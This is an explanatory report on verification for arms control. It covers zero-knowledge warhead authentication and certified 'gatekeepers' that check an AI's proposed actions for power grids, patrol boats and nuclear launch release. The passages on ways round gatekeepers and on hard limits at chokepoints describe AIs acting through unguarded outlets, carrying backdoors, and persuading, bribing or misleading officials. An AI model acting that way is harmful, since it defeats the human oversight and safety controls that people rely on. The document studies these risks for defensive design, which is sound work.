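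An item identical to the reference gave a flat result, and a genuine item would deviate from N by at least as much 47 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one, the chance of a genuine item deviating by at least as much was below one in a million billion.

Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate as much as this fake did 1.3 per cent of the time, so a rule strict enough to catch the fake would also reject about 13 genuine warheads in every thousand. More neutrons or repeated tests would better distinguish genuine items from fakes. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect a skilled forgery.

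A failed test also reveals secrets. If the neutron source broke down before the exposure in the example above, the detector would show 400 bubbles and the inspector could work out that the warhead would have added 600. Small errors in alignment could leak the design gradually over many inspections. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the detectors before counting, so that nobody knows which position each came from. Glaser and Goldston would have the detectors photographed on film that stays undeveloped, then let the host check them privately before the inspector does. The film acts as a commitment, because the host cannot then alter the result unnoticed. However, a host that could withhold a bad result could present a fake warhead and blame the equipment when it failed.

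### The MIT method

Fast neutrons are affected mainly by how much material they pass through, and only weakly by which isotopes it contains. Isotopes are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons, and a warhead needs particular isotopes of uranium or plutonium. Glaser and Goldston's simulations suggest that lower-energy neutrons could be used to distinguish weapon-grade plutonium from a less pure grade. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed measuring nuclear resonance fluorescence instead.

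Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at its own set of energies and then emits gamma rays. The MIT group sends a beam through the warhead and then into a foil whose composition only the host knows. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays at uranium-238's energies reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's emission. Detectors shielded from the warhead measure only this emission. The inspector cannot tell whether a weak signal comes from a lot of uranium-238 in the warhead or very little in the foil. But the reference and a genuine item should give the same signal when measured with the same foil.

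Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested this on depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic, which stood in for explosives. Their fakes had lead in place of uranium, with the same mass per unit area to within 1 per cent. They proposed an alarm at three standard deviations from the reference. The difference was 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations for the all-lead fakes, 4.6 for a fake with half its uranium replaced, and 1.7 for a genuine item. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are much thicker, and they estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one published uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

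This method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's spectrum. Uranium-238 emits at several energies, and each gives an equation relating the warhead to the foil, so an inspector with enough equations might solve for both. To prevent this, Vavrek and colleagues propose putting extra plates of warhead material in the beam. The inspector could then estimate at most the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates.

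Testing from more angles makes it harder to substitute an object with the right material but the wrong shape, but it also reveals more of the design. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) reconstructed simulated spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 readings, each a single number with 1 per cent noise. They assumed a perfectly symmetrical object with a known centre and left out the foil, so an inspector would find reconstruction much harder. Even so, the number of readings needs a limit, as does the number of PANDA certificates.

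### Since the first experiments

Later work has concentrated on equipment that both sides can trust. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a counter with no software or digital chips. It has about 500 ordinary electronic components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows, one of which corresponds to an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. With a foil concealing the exact amounts, it distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations, using data from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The team has not yet tested plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape.

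One proposed check against tampering has the inspector supply several copies of the instrument. The host picks two, takes the rest apart, and lets the inspection use either of the two. If the inspector had doctored two of ten copies, the chance that the host would leave those two intact is 1 in 45.

No treaty has adopted any of these methods. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another party. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

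### The reference warhead

A match shows only that an item is the same as the reference. Marleau and colleagues note that all the items a host declares could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. Vavrek and colleagues leave open the question of how to authenticate the reference, since the answer requires classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile. Princeton University (2016) also listed this problem as unresolved when it announced the cube experiment.

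The usual proposal is for the inspector to choose a warhead at random from missiles on active duty. A state relies on those missiles to deter attack and would weaken itself by arming them with fakes. It might still plant a few, so Marleau and colleagues suggest drawing several warheads and checking that they match. If a tenth of a large missile force carried identical fakes, a single draw would be a fake 10 per cent of the time, but five draws would all be fakes only once in 100,000 tries. If the draws included both real and fake warheads, they would not match. Goldston's *Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* describes a later version in which the inspector selects warheads from the deployed force, the host selects others from storage, and all of them are sent to be dismantled.

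Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, object in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* that a template may leak secrets and works only for warheads of the same design. They would train a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise a real warhead, instead of using a reference. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step. With this method, the inspector would have to trust whoever chose the simulated warheads, which is harder to justify than trusting a missile that the host depends on.

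### Matching a reference and meeting a specification

A proof certificate for an AI system relies on a specification that somebody had to choose, not on a reference object. That makes it more like the list of attributes, and it has the same weakness. But both governments can read a specification, whereas the inspecting side never sees what the reference warhead contains.

Random selection works for warheads because the host has its own reasons to put real ones on its missiles. A state has no comparable reason to write a safety specification without loopholes. An inspector could pick an AI model at random from those a government uses, and cryptographic commitments would make it easy to prove that other copies have identical weights, without the noise or misalignment that affects neutron counts. A match is enough for a warhead treaty, which aims to remove objects like the ones on the missiles.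 But a treaty on AI safety is about behaviour, and identical weights would show only that the copies are the same model, not that the model is safe.

Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions about the world. The warhead protocol needs no theory of how a bomb works, so it avoids the kind of dispute over modelling that arose when governments estimated the size of underground nuclear tests. It does assume that any important difference between two objects will show at some angle and energy that the inspector can choose. Physicists can test that assumption on samples. The corresponding assumption for an AI model, that any dangerous behaviour will appear in some agreed set of tests, is much less safe. A warhead absorbs neutrons in the same way whoever measures it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its inputs, and some inputs may trigger a backdoor.

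The other large difference is that an AI model can be copied. Once a warhead has passed the test, inspectors can seal it and follow it until the host takes it apart. Replacing it requires scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Deleting an AI model does not eliminate it if another copy exists. The owner can also retrain a model or connect it to new tools after an inspection.

Neither method can find what a state fails to declare. Glaser and Goldston call the search for covert warheads very important but leave it outside their protocol. A copy of a model's weights is easier to hide than a warhead, because it needs only a few disks until somebody runs it, while a warhead needs special material, guards and somewhere to keep it.

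## Certifying a gatekeeper instead of the AI model

PANDA analyzes every weight of the network it certifies, and a warhead inspection requires access to the warhead. A frontier AI model is too large for PANDA's approach, and its owner may replace it within months. Omohundro instead suggested checking each action the model proposes. The certificate then covers a gatekeeper, a program small enough for people to read, while the AI model stays secret and unexamined.

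### From proposal to action

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA uses the word "gatekeeper" for two arrangements. In one, developers prove before deployment that a trained AI controller meets the specification. The resulting certificate covers only that network, so it lapses when they retrain it.

In the other arrangement, the check takes place while the system runs, and nobody has to prove anything about the AI.

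1. The AI proposes an action, such as raising a power station's output, and attaches a certificate.
2. The gatekeeper checks the certificate against the world model and the specification. The certificate has to show that after this action a simple backup controller could still, with high probability, bring the system back to safety.
3. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead.
4. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the backup controller takes over.

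The backup controller needs no new proof in step 4 because the previous check already showed that it could recover from the present state. This follows by induction, since the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover and every action that passes the check leads to another such state. The backup doesn't have to be efficient, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

The certificates in step 1 stay on site. The declaring state sends its treaty partner only one proof about the gatekeeper, showing that the system meets the specification whatever the AI proposes.

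Control engineers developed a similar design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but cannot be verified, a simple controller that can be, and a switch that chooses between them. Engineers call this family of methods runtime assurance. In classic Simplex designs, they must work out in advance every state from which the simple controller can recover. Dalrymple's version borrows from a later variant that checks only the state the system is about to enter. For physical systems, Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the three parts and proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together.

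Shielding is the corresponding method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. A shield uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are too dangerous in each state, and blocks them. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects that such methods either need an accurate explicit model or fully known equations, or fail on large problems. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points to another difficulty in power grids, the enormous number of combinations of separate choices open to an operator. A hundred lines that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ settings, too many for any shield to list. A gatekeeper that checks one proposal at a time doesn't need to list them, and leaves the search to the AI.

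### A grid controller in full

Suppose x is the difference, in hertz, between a power grid's frequency and its normal value. Every few seconds the AI chooses an adjustment u, and the difference becomes

0.9x + u + w,

where w is a disturbance, such as a factory shutting down its machines. The world model assumes that w is never larger than 0.1 in either direction, and the specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The gatekeeper admits u only if 0.9x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4. Otherwise it applies the fallback, u = −0.1x.

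Some control is necessary here. Without it, if w is 0.1 at every step, x climbs from 0 to 0.52 in seven steps and keeps rising towards 1.

The proof has two parts. First, while x is in the safe range, the fallback passes the gatekeeper's test, because 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x, which is at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in size. So 0.9x + u is at most 0.4 in size whether the gatekeeper admits the AI's action or substitutes the fallback. Second, the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the next x is at most 0.5 in size. A grid that starts in the safe range therefore never leaves it.

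The table follows four steps in which the disturbance is always 0.1.

| x | AI proposes | 0.9x + u | Gatekeeper | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Admits it | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | Applies the fallback, −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 | Admits it | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.725 | Applies the fallback, −0.025 | 0.3 |

Nothing in the proof refers to the AI. It would hold if the proposals came from a random-number generator or a saboteur.

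Suppose the world model is wrong and a large power station fails, so that w is 0.2. If the AI had just steered 0.9x + u to 0.4, x becomes 0.6 and the grid is outside its safe range. The proof is still valid, because it concerns a grid on which w never exceeds 0.1, but it doesn't help with the next step. At 0.6 the fallback brings 0.9x + u to 0.48, which fails the gatekeeper's test, and if disturbances of 0.2 continue, the fallback lets x drift towards 1. The gatekeeper can calculate w from the old x, the adjustment and the new x, but only after the disturbance has happened.

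The AI's behaviour matters again when the world model is wrong. An AI that always steered back to zero, with u = −0.9x, would have kept x within 0.2 during the same failure. An AI that ran the grid at the edge of the permitted range, perhaps because that was cheaper, would have left no margin. AI systems that search hard for reward may well end up in such states. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut, which its model predicts is safe only because the data contain no forklifts there.

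Two gatekeepers that are each correct can also fail together. Suppose two countries share this grid, and each gatekeeper's proof counts the other country's adjustments as part of the disturbance. When x is zero, each gatekeeper will allow an adjustment of 0.4. If both AIs propose it at once, x jumps to 0.8. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes a total disturbance of at most 0.1, and the other country's adjustment exceeds that. To prevent this, the two countries would have to certify the controllers together or agree on how far each may move the frequency.

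### Harm compared with doing nothing

A fixed range suits a frequency, but most harm is harder to define. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a broader specification:

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The world model runs each scenario twice with the same weather, equipment faults and other chance events, once with the AI in control and once with it idle. A scenario counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

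Suppose a storm is about to black out a town. The AI reroutes power and keeps the town supplied, but a village loses its supply and a patient on a home ventilator dies. The specification counts this outcome against the AI, even though the AI protected far more people than it hurt, and would have counted nothing against it for letting the town go dark. Because the specification penalises new victims and ignores failures to help, an AI that never acts satisfies it. A separate performance target is needed to make the AI useful.

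The comparison also makes the specification weaker than a fixed range in some cases. In the example, seven consecutive disturbances of 0.1 would take an uncontrolled grid out of its safe range. A controller that let the same people lose power in that scenario would not have harmed anyone who would have been safe without it.

Two governments would have to settle several details that the formula leaves open, including the period the limit covers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict for a whole year, but applied to each hour it would allow up to a 58 per cent chance of at least one such harm in a year. Under the formula, a scenario with one victim also counts the same as a scenario with a million. "Someone" would have to include people across the border, whom a government writing a specification for its own grid might easily leave out.

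### What ARIA's application projects have shown

ARIA's 2024 call for applications offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting until March 2026. The teams were to collect requirements and data, write models by hand and produce test problems of increasing difficulty. A second phase would have turned some of the pilots into products, and ARIA hoped an operator would be using one by 2028. ARIA dropped that phase when it moved its application work to cybersecurity. The pilots could show where a gatekeeper would be useful and what it would need, but they were not meant to put one into service.

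The energy project has published the most detailed results. SAGEflex, which ran at Oxford from February 2025 to May 2026, aimed to coordinate the millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric cars that homes are adding to Britain's grid. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, grid operators will not adopt reinforcement learning for this job because it lacks safety guarantees. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 small neural networks, one for each simulated home on a standard test grid. Each network controlled one device using only local information, such as the electricity price and the voltage at the house.

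On one test day, networks trained only to save money pushed the highest voltage to 8.6 per cent above normal, above the 5 per cent limit. Zhou and colleagues then trained them with a penalty for breaking the limit, and the peak fell to 6.0 per cent. Operating costs rose by about 6 per cent, from $4,452 to $4,724. Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. A penalty discourages violations but cannot rule them out, and the voltage still broke the limit.

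A gatekeeper for this network would face a problem that the example grid avoids, because homes break the voltage limit only when hundreds of them act together. The gatekeeper would therefore need to see every home's plans, which would lose the main advantage of a design without communication. Alternatively, each home could get a fixed allowance that is safe in combination with all the others, but allowances set for the worst case would probably waste much of the flexibility the project was trying to use.

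The other main result in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* is that AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency by limiting the power of their chips. A gatekeeper might one day supervise the controllers from both results.

Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford to design trials with safe and reliable AI. AstraZeneca and Birmingham have another application project, which the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page lists as active until November 2027. Work outside the programme suggests a problem such projects will have to overcome. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) compared how two AI agents turned published rules on who may join a trial into formal code. Trivial shortcuts could satisfy the verifier, so its approval was not good evidence that the two agents had understood a rule in the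 same way. A gatekeeper that enforced such code could exclude eligible patients even if its proof was valid.

ARIA also named telecommunications, where an AI might decide from moment to moment how a mobile mast uses its radio channels. Researchers have analysed simplified models of AI applications for mobile networks to find how much energy can be saved before customers start to lose service. This helps to set a gatekeeper's limits, but they would still have to be enforced on a working network. A supply-chain team led by the start-up HASH has also done preparatory work, interviewing more than 80 people in the drug industry and building mathematical models of their processes.

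ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, partly to contain AI agents. It had already noted in its 2024 call that software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification implicitly contains the world model. For example, a rule that an agent may write only to certain files requires no model of weather, patients or power lines. Two governments would therefore have much less science to argue about, but would still have to agree on what the agent should be able to access.

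### What a rival gains

To check the example grid, a rival needs the gatekeeper's code, the equation, the limit on w and the two-part proof, which together fit on a page. It does not need the AI's weights, training data or name. Unlike a PANDA proof, this one does not grow with the network, so a government could put a model with a trillion parameters behind the gatekeeper without making the proof longer.

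Unlike PANDA's, the certificate also stays valid when the model changes, because it covers every possible proposal, including those from models not yet built. Frontier models improve every few months, so a treaty that required a new certificate for each one would soon have a backlog.

The declaring state also benefits, because it doesn't need to trust the AI it uses, which might be a foreign model whose developer planted a backdoor. If the world model is right, a backdoor could at worst push the system to the edge of the permitted range.

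However, changing the world model invalidates the certificate. Delgrange proposes that AI agents continually compare their models with reality and update them, which makes sense in a warehouse. Between rivals, each update would require a new proof, and the checking state would have to decide whether the change reflected better science or created a loophole. The two sides could agree that either may tighten its model at any time, for instance by assuming larger disturbances, but may loosen it only with the other's consent.

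Publishing the world model also exposes the grid's weak points, since anyone who reads the example gatekeeper's code learns that a sudden disturbance of more than 0.1 could take the grid out of its safe range. The declaring state could hide this number behind a cryptographic commitment and prove in zero knowledge that the rule leaves enough room for it. The checking state would then know that the proof was sound, but could not judge whether the hidden number was realistic. ARIA funds a project by Berrang, Giacobbe and Yang Zhang on verifying AI safety while protecting privacy.

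### Assistants and advice

ARIA wanted its first applications in fields with settled science, good measurements and behaviour that does not change greatly with small differences in starting conditions. A general-purpose assistant falls far short of those conditions. In a talk, Ammann described the restriction to specific tasks as "strategic narrowness" and argued that it may be the key to safe transformative AI. Under a treaty, certificates could therefore cover the AI in a power station well before they covered general-purpose chatbots.

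An assistant also lacks an obvious fallback when a reply is blocked. Silence is the simplest option and is often harmless, but a user who describes the symptoms of a heart attack needs an answer. A gatekeeper that blocked every reply would still always satisfy the specification that measures harm relative to doing nothing.

The proof does not cover actions that people take on the AI's advice. Suppose the AI in the grid example proposes an adjustment of 0.3 when x is 0.4, and the gatekeeper blocks it. The AI then recommends the same adjustment on the control-room screen. If an engineer makes the adjustment by hand, the frequency changes exactly as it would have if the gatekeeper had allowed it.

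For a grid, one remedy is to send the engineers' commands through the gatekeeper too, although engineers will want to override it when its model is wrong. Ammann's thesis suggests another, a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. This works when the recommendation is a schedule or a dose that a program can check, but less well when the AI can add a paragraph arguing that the engineer should ignore the schedule. When a doctor or a minister takes an AI assistant's advice, no gatekeeper checks the decision before it takes effect.

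### Ways round the gatekeeper

The proof covers only the actions that pass through the gatekeeper. A real installation may have network connections, maintenance equipment and control panels, any of which could let the AI affect the world by another route. Engineers can list these outlets and close them, but the proof cannot show that the list is complete, because that depends on the building and the people in it. The proof also cannot show that a rival has installed the gatekeeper, which requires evidence about the machine.

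Since 2024, openly available AI has created a larger way to bypass gatekeepers. ARIA intended gatekeepers to give the public a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It has since concluded that progress in AI falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper on a power grid restrains the AI that runs the grid, but it doesn't restrain the same model when someone else runs it on another computer. The certificate is as useful as before to a treaty partner worried about the grid, but it provides no evidence about what the model could do elsewhere.

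### Military systems

Some military rules suit a gatekeeper well. Suppose two navies agree to keep autonomous patrol boats out of a zone. A boat moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 0.5 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop. The gatekeeper would reject any command that would leave the boat unable to stop before the boundary, allowing for currents, and would brake instead. Neither side would have to define harm or reveal how the boat chooses its route.

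The difficulty with a military system is that an enemy may deliberately exceed the limit on w. In the example grid, that limit was a claim about factories and power stations, which are not adversaries. At sea, an opponent can send false satellite-navigation signals that make the boat's computer place it a kilometre from its true position. The world model would have to include the worst that an opponent can do. That requires estimating secret capabilities, and each side would be reluctant to publish its estimate and quick to doubt the other's.

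Open code also helps an opponent, who can study the gatekeeper's rules and try to create situations in which it rejects every proposal, forcing the system onto its fallback. A patrol boat would then stop in the water, and an air-defence system might hold fire, which is what an attacker would want.

A specification based on preventing harm also doesn't work for weapons, because they are meant to cause harm. Negotiators would instead need rules about permitted targets, and recognising a target usually depends on a neural network. The gatekeeper would then rely on the kind of component that the parties were trying to avoid certifying.

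### A gatekeeper too strict to use

A more cautious world model makes the proof more convincing but allows the AI fewer actions. In the example grid, suppose the checking state insists on a larger limit, D, for the disturbance. To keep x within 0.5, the gatekeeper can admit u only if |0.9x + u| ≤ 0.5 − D, and the fallback has to react more strongly to meet the same condition.

| Assumed limit on the disturbance | Limit on 0.9x + u | Range of choices for u | Fallback |
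|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1x |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3x |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5x |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7x |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.9x |

With a limit of 0.2, the failed power station no longer breaks the guarantee. Once the limit reaches 0.5, the gatekeeper admits only one action in each state, so the AI contributes nothing, and beyond 0.5 no controller can pass. The fallback also needs a larger adjustment at the edge of the safe range, 0.45 in the bottom row compared with 0.05 in the top row, so the operator has to keep nine times as much power in reserve.

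Operators would notice such costs. In the Oxford simulation, a penalty that reduced voltage violations without eliminating them added about 6 per cent to the day's bill, and a hard guarantee would probably add more. If a gatekeeper makes a state's grid much more expensive to run, the state has a reason to switch the gatekeeper off or leave the treaty.

A rival might want this outcome. Each extra disturbance it adds to the world model looks prudent but also raises the other side's costs. Applying the same rules to both countries reduces the temptation but does not remove it, because a country with an old and fragile grid pays more for the same safety margin than one with a new grid. Each government could reasonably ask the other to justify a proposed disturbance with records of past failures, and to accept the same limit at home.

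## Human control of nuclear launch: from a shared pledge to a provable statement

A gatekeeper enforces whatever specification its owners write, so two rivals must agree on a rule before either can offer the other a useful certificate. The United States and China already agree on one principle for nuclear launch. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

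### Where the pledge stands

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). An official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the statement, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024).

Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, China had declined to sign a broader, non-binding blueprint that promised human control "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Sixty of the 100 countries present adopted it (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024). The blueprint covers actions that inform a decision to use the weapons as well as those that carry it out. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, which leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning and planning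 systems that inform it.

Donald Trump's administration has added to the pledge without making it more precise. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

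Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him to is still involved. The account is also Bessent's, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The Lima sentence is still the clearest nuclear commitment the two countries share.

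Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Yet Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces. Whatever Russia's motives, its complaint about definitions is fair, and a formal specification is one way to address it.

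### Writing the rule down

Software deals in events, such as a message arriving or an order going out, and a decision is not one of them. A run of the command software is the sequence of events from the moment somebody switches it on. A first attempt at the rule is that in every run, a release order follows only a valid authorisation from a designated person. In symbols, for every run and every order o,

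release(o) at step i ⇒ valid(o) at some step j < i.

Here valid(o) means that an authorisation of o has arrived, digitally signed by someone on a list D. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The first attempt accepts several runs that it should reject.

| Run | Why the rule accepts it | Repair |
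|---|---|---|
| An official authorises one launch, and the software issues the order twice | Both orders follow an authorisation | Each authorisation counts once |
| An official authorises a launch and cancels it, and the missile goes anyway | The authorisation still came first | A cancellation voids the authorisation |
| An official signs a standing order in January, and a computer acts on it in June when its sensors report an attack | Five months earlier is still earlier | The authorisation expires after T minutes |

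The third run is the most important, because the machine makes the decision in June and a human signature from January makes it legal. With all three repairs, the rule becomes:

*Each release order follows a valid authorisation of that exact order, which arrived at most T minutes earlier, which no other release has used, and which no cancellation has voided since it arrived.*

A small program, here called the release module, can follow this rule. It keeps a list of open authorisations and deletes expired ones before doing anything else.

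1. When an authorisation arrives, the module checks the signature against D and checks that the message has a new serial number. If both checks pass, it adds the authorisation to the list.
2. When a signed cancellation arrives, it deletes the matching entry.
3. When the launch system asks for a release order, the module looks for an entry that matches the order exactly. If it finds one, it deletes the entry and issues the order. Otherwise it does nothing.

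The proof uses induction, like the one for the grid controller. It shows that whenever the module consults its list, every entry is a valid, unexpired authorisation that nobody has cancelled or used. This is true at the start, when the list is empty. Step 1 adds only valid new authorisations, and everything else the module does removes entries. The module sends release orders only in step 3, which uses up one entry per order, so every order has its own authorisation.

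The module would also satisfy the rule if it never released anything. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A nuclear force needs both, because it deters nobody if genuine orders fail to get through. The pledge concerns only safety, so its proof does not have to describe how orders travel, as a proof of liveness would.

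### What a rival could see

Neither the module nor its proof contains a secret. The two governments could write the module together, and each could check the proof with its own software. The proof holds for any list D and any time limit T, so neither side would have to reveal the values it uses.

A suspicious rival would worry about those two values, because if T were 50 years, the standing order from January would be valid again. The declaring state could publish a commitment to T and prove in zero knowledge that T is at most, say, 30 minutes. PANDA makes thousands of simple comparisons of this kind. Hiding the whole module would be harder. Two open authorisations, each timed to the second over half an hour, already give more than three million combinations, more than Berrang and colleagues' scheme could handle in two hours.

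The list D is a more serious problem. A key is a number that a computer can hold as easily as a general can, so no cryptographic proof can show that the keys on the list belong to people. Inspectors could watch officials receive their keys, but they would then know whom an attack would have to kill to prevent a launch.

Keys can also be weak. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a report, denied by the US Air Force, that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. The theorem would still be true with such a code, but anybody who guessed the code could supply a valid authorisation.

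Neither state would open the rest of its command system to remove these doubts. Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the orders to use them can survive it. A rival that knew the number of key-holders, the routes their messages take and the time limit could plan to cut the leaders off before they responded. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) lists the credibility of a second strike among the things AI puts at risk, so both governments will probably guard these details more closely than before.

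An accidental launch by either country would harm both, which is still a reason to publish the module. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) asked the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures against unauthorised or unintended use. A shared module would give such a statement some technical content, though it would not prove that any missile runs the module.

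### A person who follows a machine's advice

The proof covers what happens after an official signs. The following cases all concern what happened before that, apart from the first.

| What happens | Does it obey the rule? | Did a human control the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault releases a missile that nobody authorised | No | No |
| A computer holds an official's key and signs by itself | Yes | No |
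| An official authorises a launch because an AI reports an attack that is not happening | Yes | Disputed |
| An official chooses from three options that an AI wrote, all of them launches | Yes | Disputed |
| An AI urges a launch and the official refuses | Yes | Yes |

The third case is the most dangerous. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and an AI warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as real attacks, so only about 1 per cent of warnings are correct. A leader who trusted every warning would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake while complying fully with the certificate.

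In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a warning of five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had reported the warning as real and his superiors had launched, the release software would have worked as designed.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI may distort the information people use, shorten the time they have to think, and offer commanders menus of algorithm-generated options. It reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their command systems. A proof about software cannot establish how strongly a menu steers a commander, which is a question for psychologists.

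Negotiators could also require the software to label everything on the official's screen that came from an AI system. A stricter rule could keep AI output off that screen, and proofs like those showing that seL4 limits how information moves between programs could establish this for a particular computer. But such proofs would not cover an adviser who reads the AI's report and phones the official. A minimum delay between a warning and an authorisation would give the official time to think, but a rival would then know how long it had to strike first.

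Each of these properties is much narrower than controllability, the claim that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system in the situations it will meet. The release module establishes one part of controllability, a veto, because nothing launches if nobody on the list signs. A veto is useful only to someone who has accurate information and enough time, and who would recognise a bad recommendation. Those conditions depend on people and circumstances, so they can change from one crisis to the next while the software stays the same.

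The gap is wider for a general-purpose AI system. Software can guard a missile launch because it takes a single, recognisable act. An AI that advises a government on everything from taxes to troop movements has no such act to guard, and people could lose control of it gradually while approving every step.

### Hard limits at chokepoints

Tegmark and Omohundro also worry about the military personnel who carry out the launch rules in classified manuals, because advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They propose "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that allows an action only if it meets a formal specification. For example, computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers would make only sequences with a proof of safety.

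Tegmark and Omohundro trace how this would stop a terrorist group that wants AI to help it release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would reject a design without a safety proof, data-centre chips would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. The attackers need every step, so one working limit would stop them. These limits do not require a formal definition of harm to humanity, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that much of the benefit can come from properties that are easy to specify, especially in cybersecurity.

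They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it. This is right about a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. In practice, the usual difficulty is that a proof exists but is too long to find, so the system may be safe without a certificate. A real attacker can also exploit something the axioms leave out, such as a chip's heat or timing.

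The limits work against terrorists because they buy their equipment. A state that makes its own chips can leave the limits out of some of them, and a state that owns missiles can wire a second path to them that bypasses the release module, just as it could bypass a gatekeeper.

Advice is a harder case because it passes through the chokepoint legitimately. In the false-warning example, the release module works correctly and the official makes the mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro want precisely specified conditions for each possible action. If meeting those conditions were enough to launch a missile, a machine would be making the decision that Biden and Xi reserved for humans. If a human decision were also required, the conditions could make manipulation harder, for instance by requiring three signatures. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of misleading any one official would have only a 0.1 per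 cent chance of misleading three who judged independently. But if all three read the same false warning on the same screen, the chance could stay close to 10 per cent.

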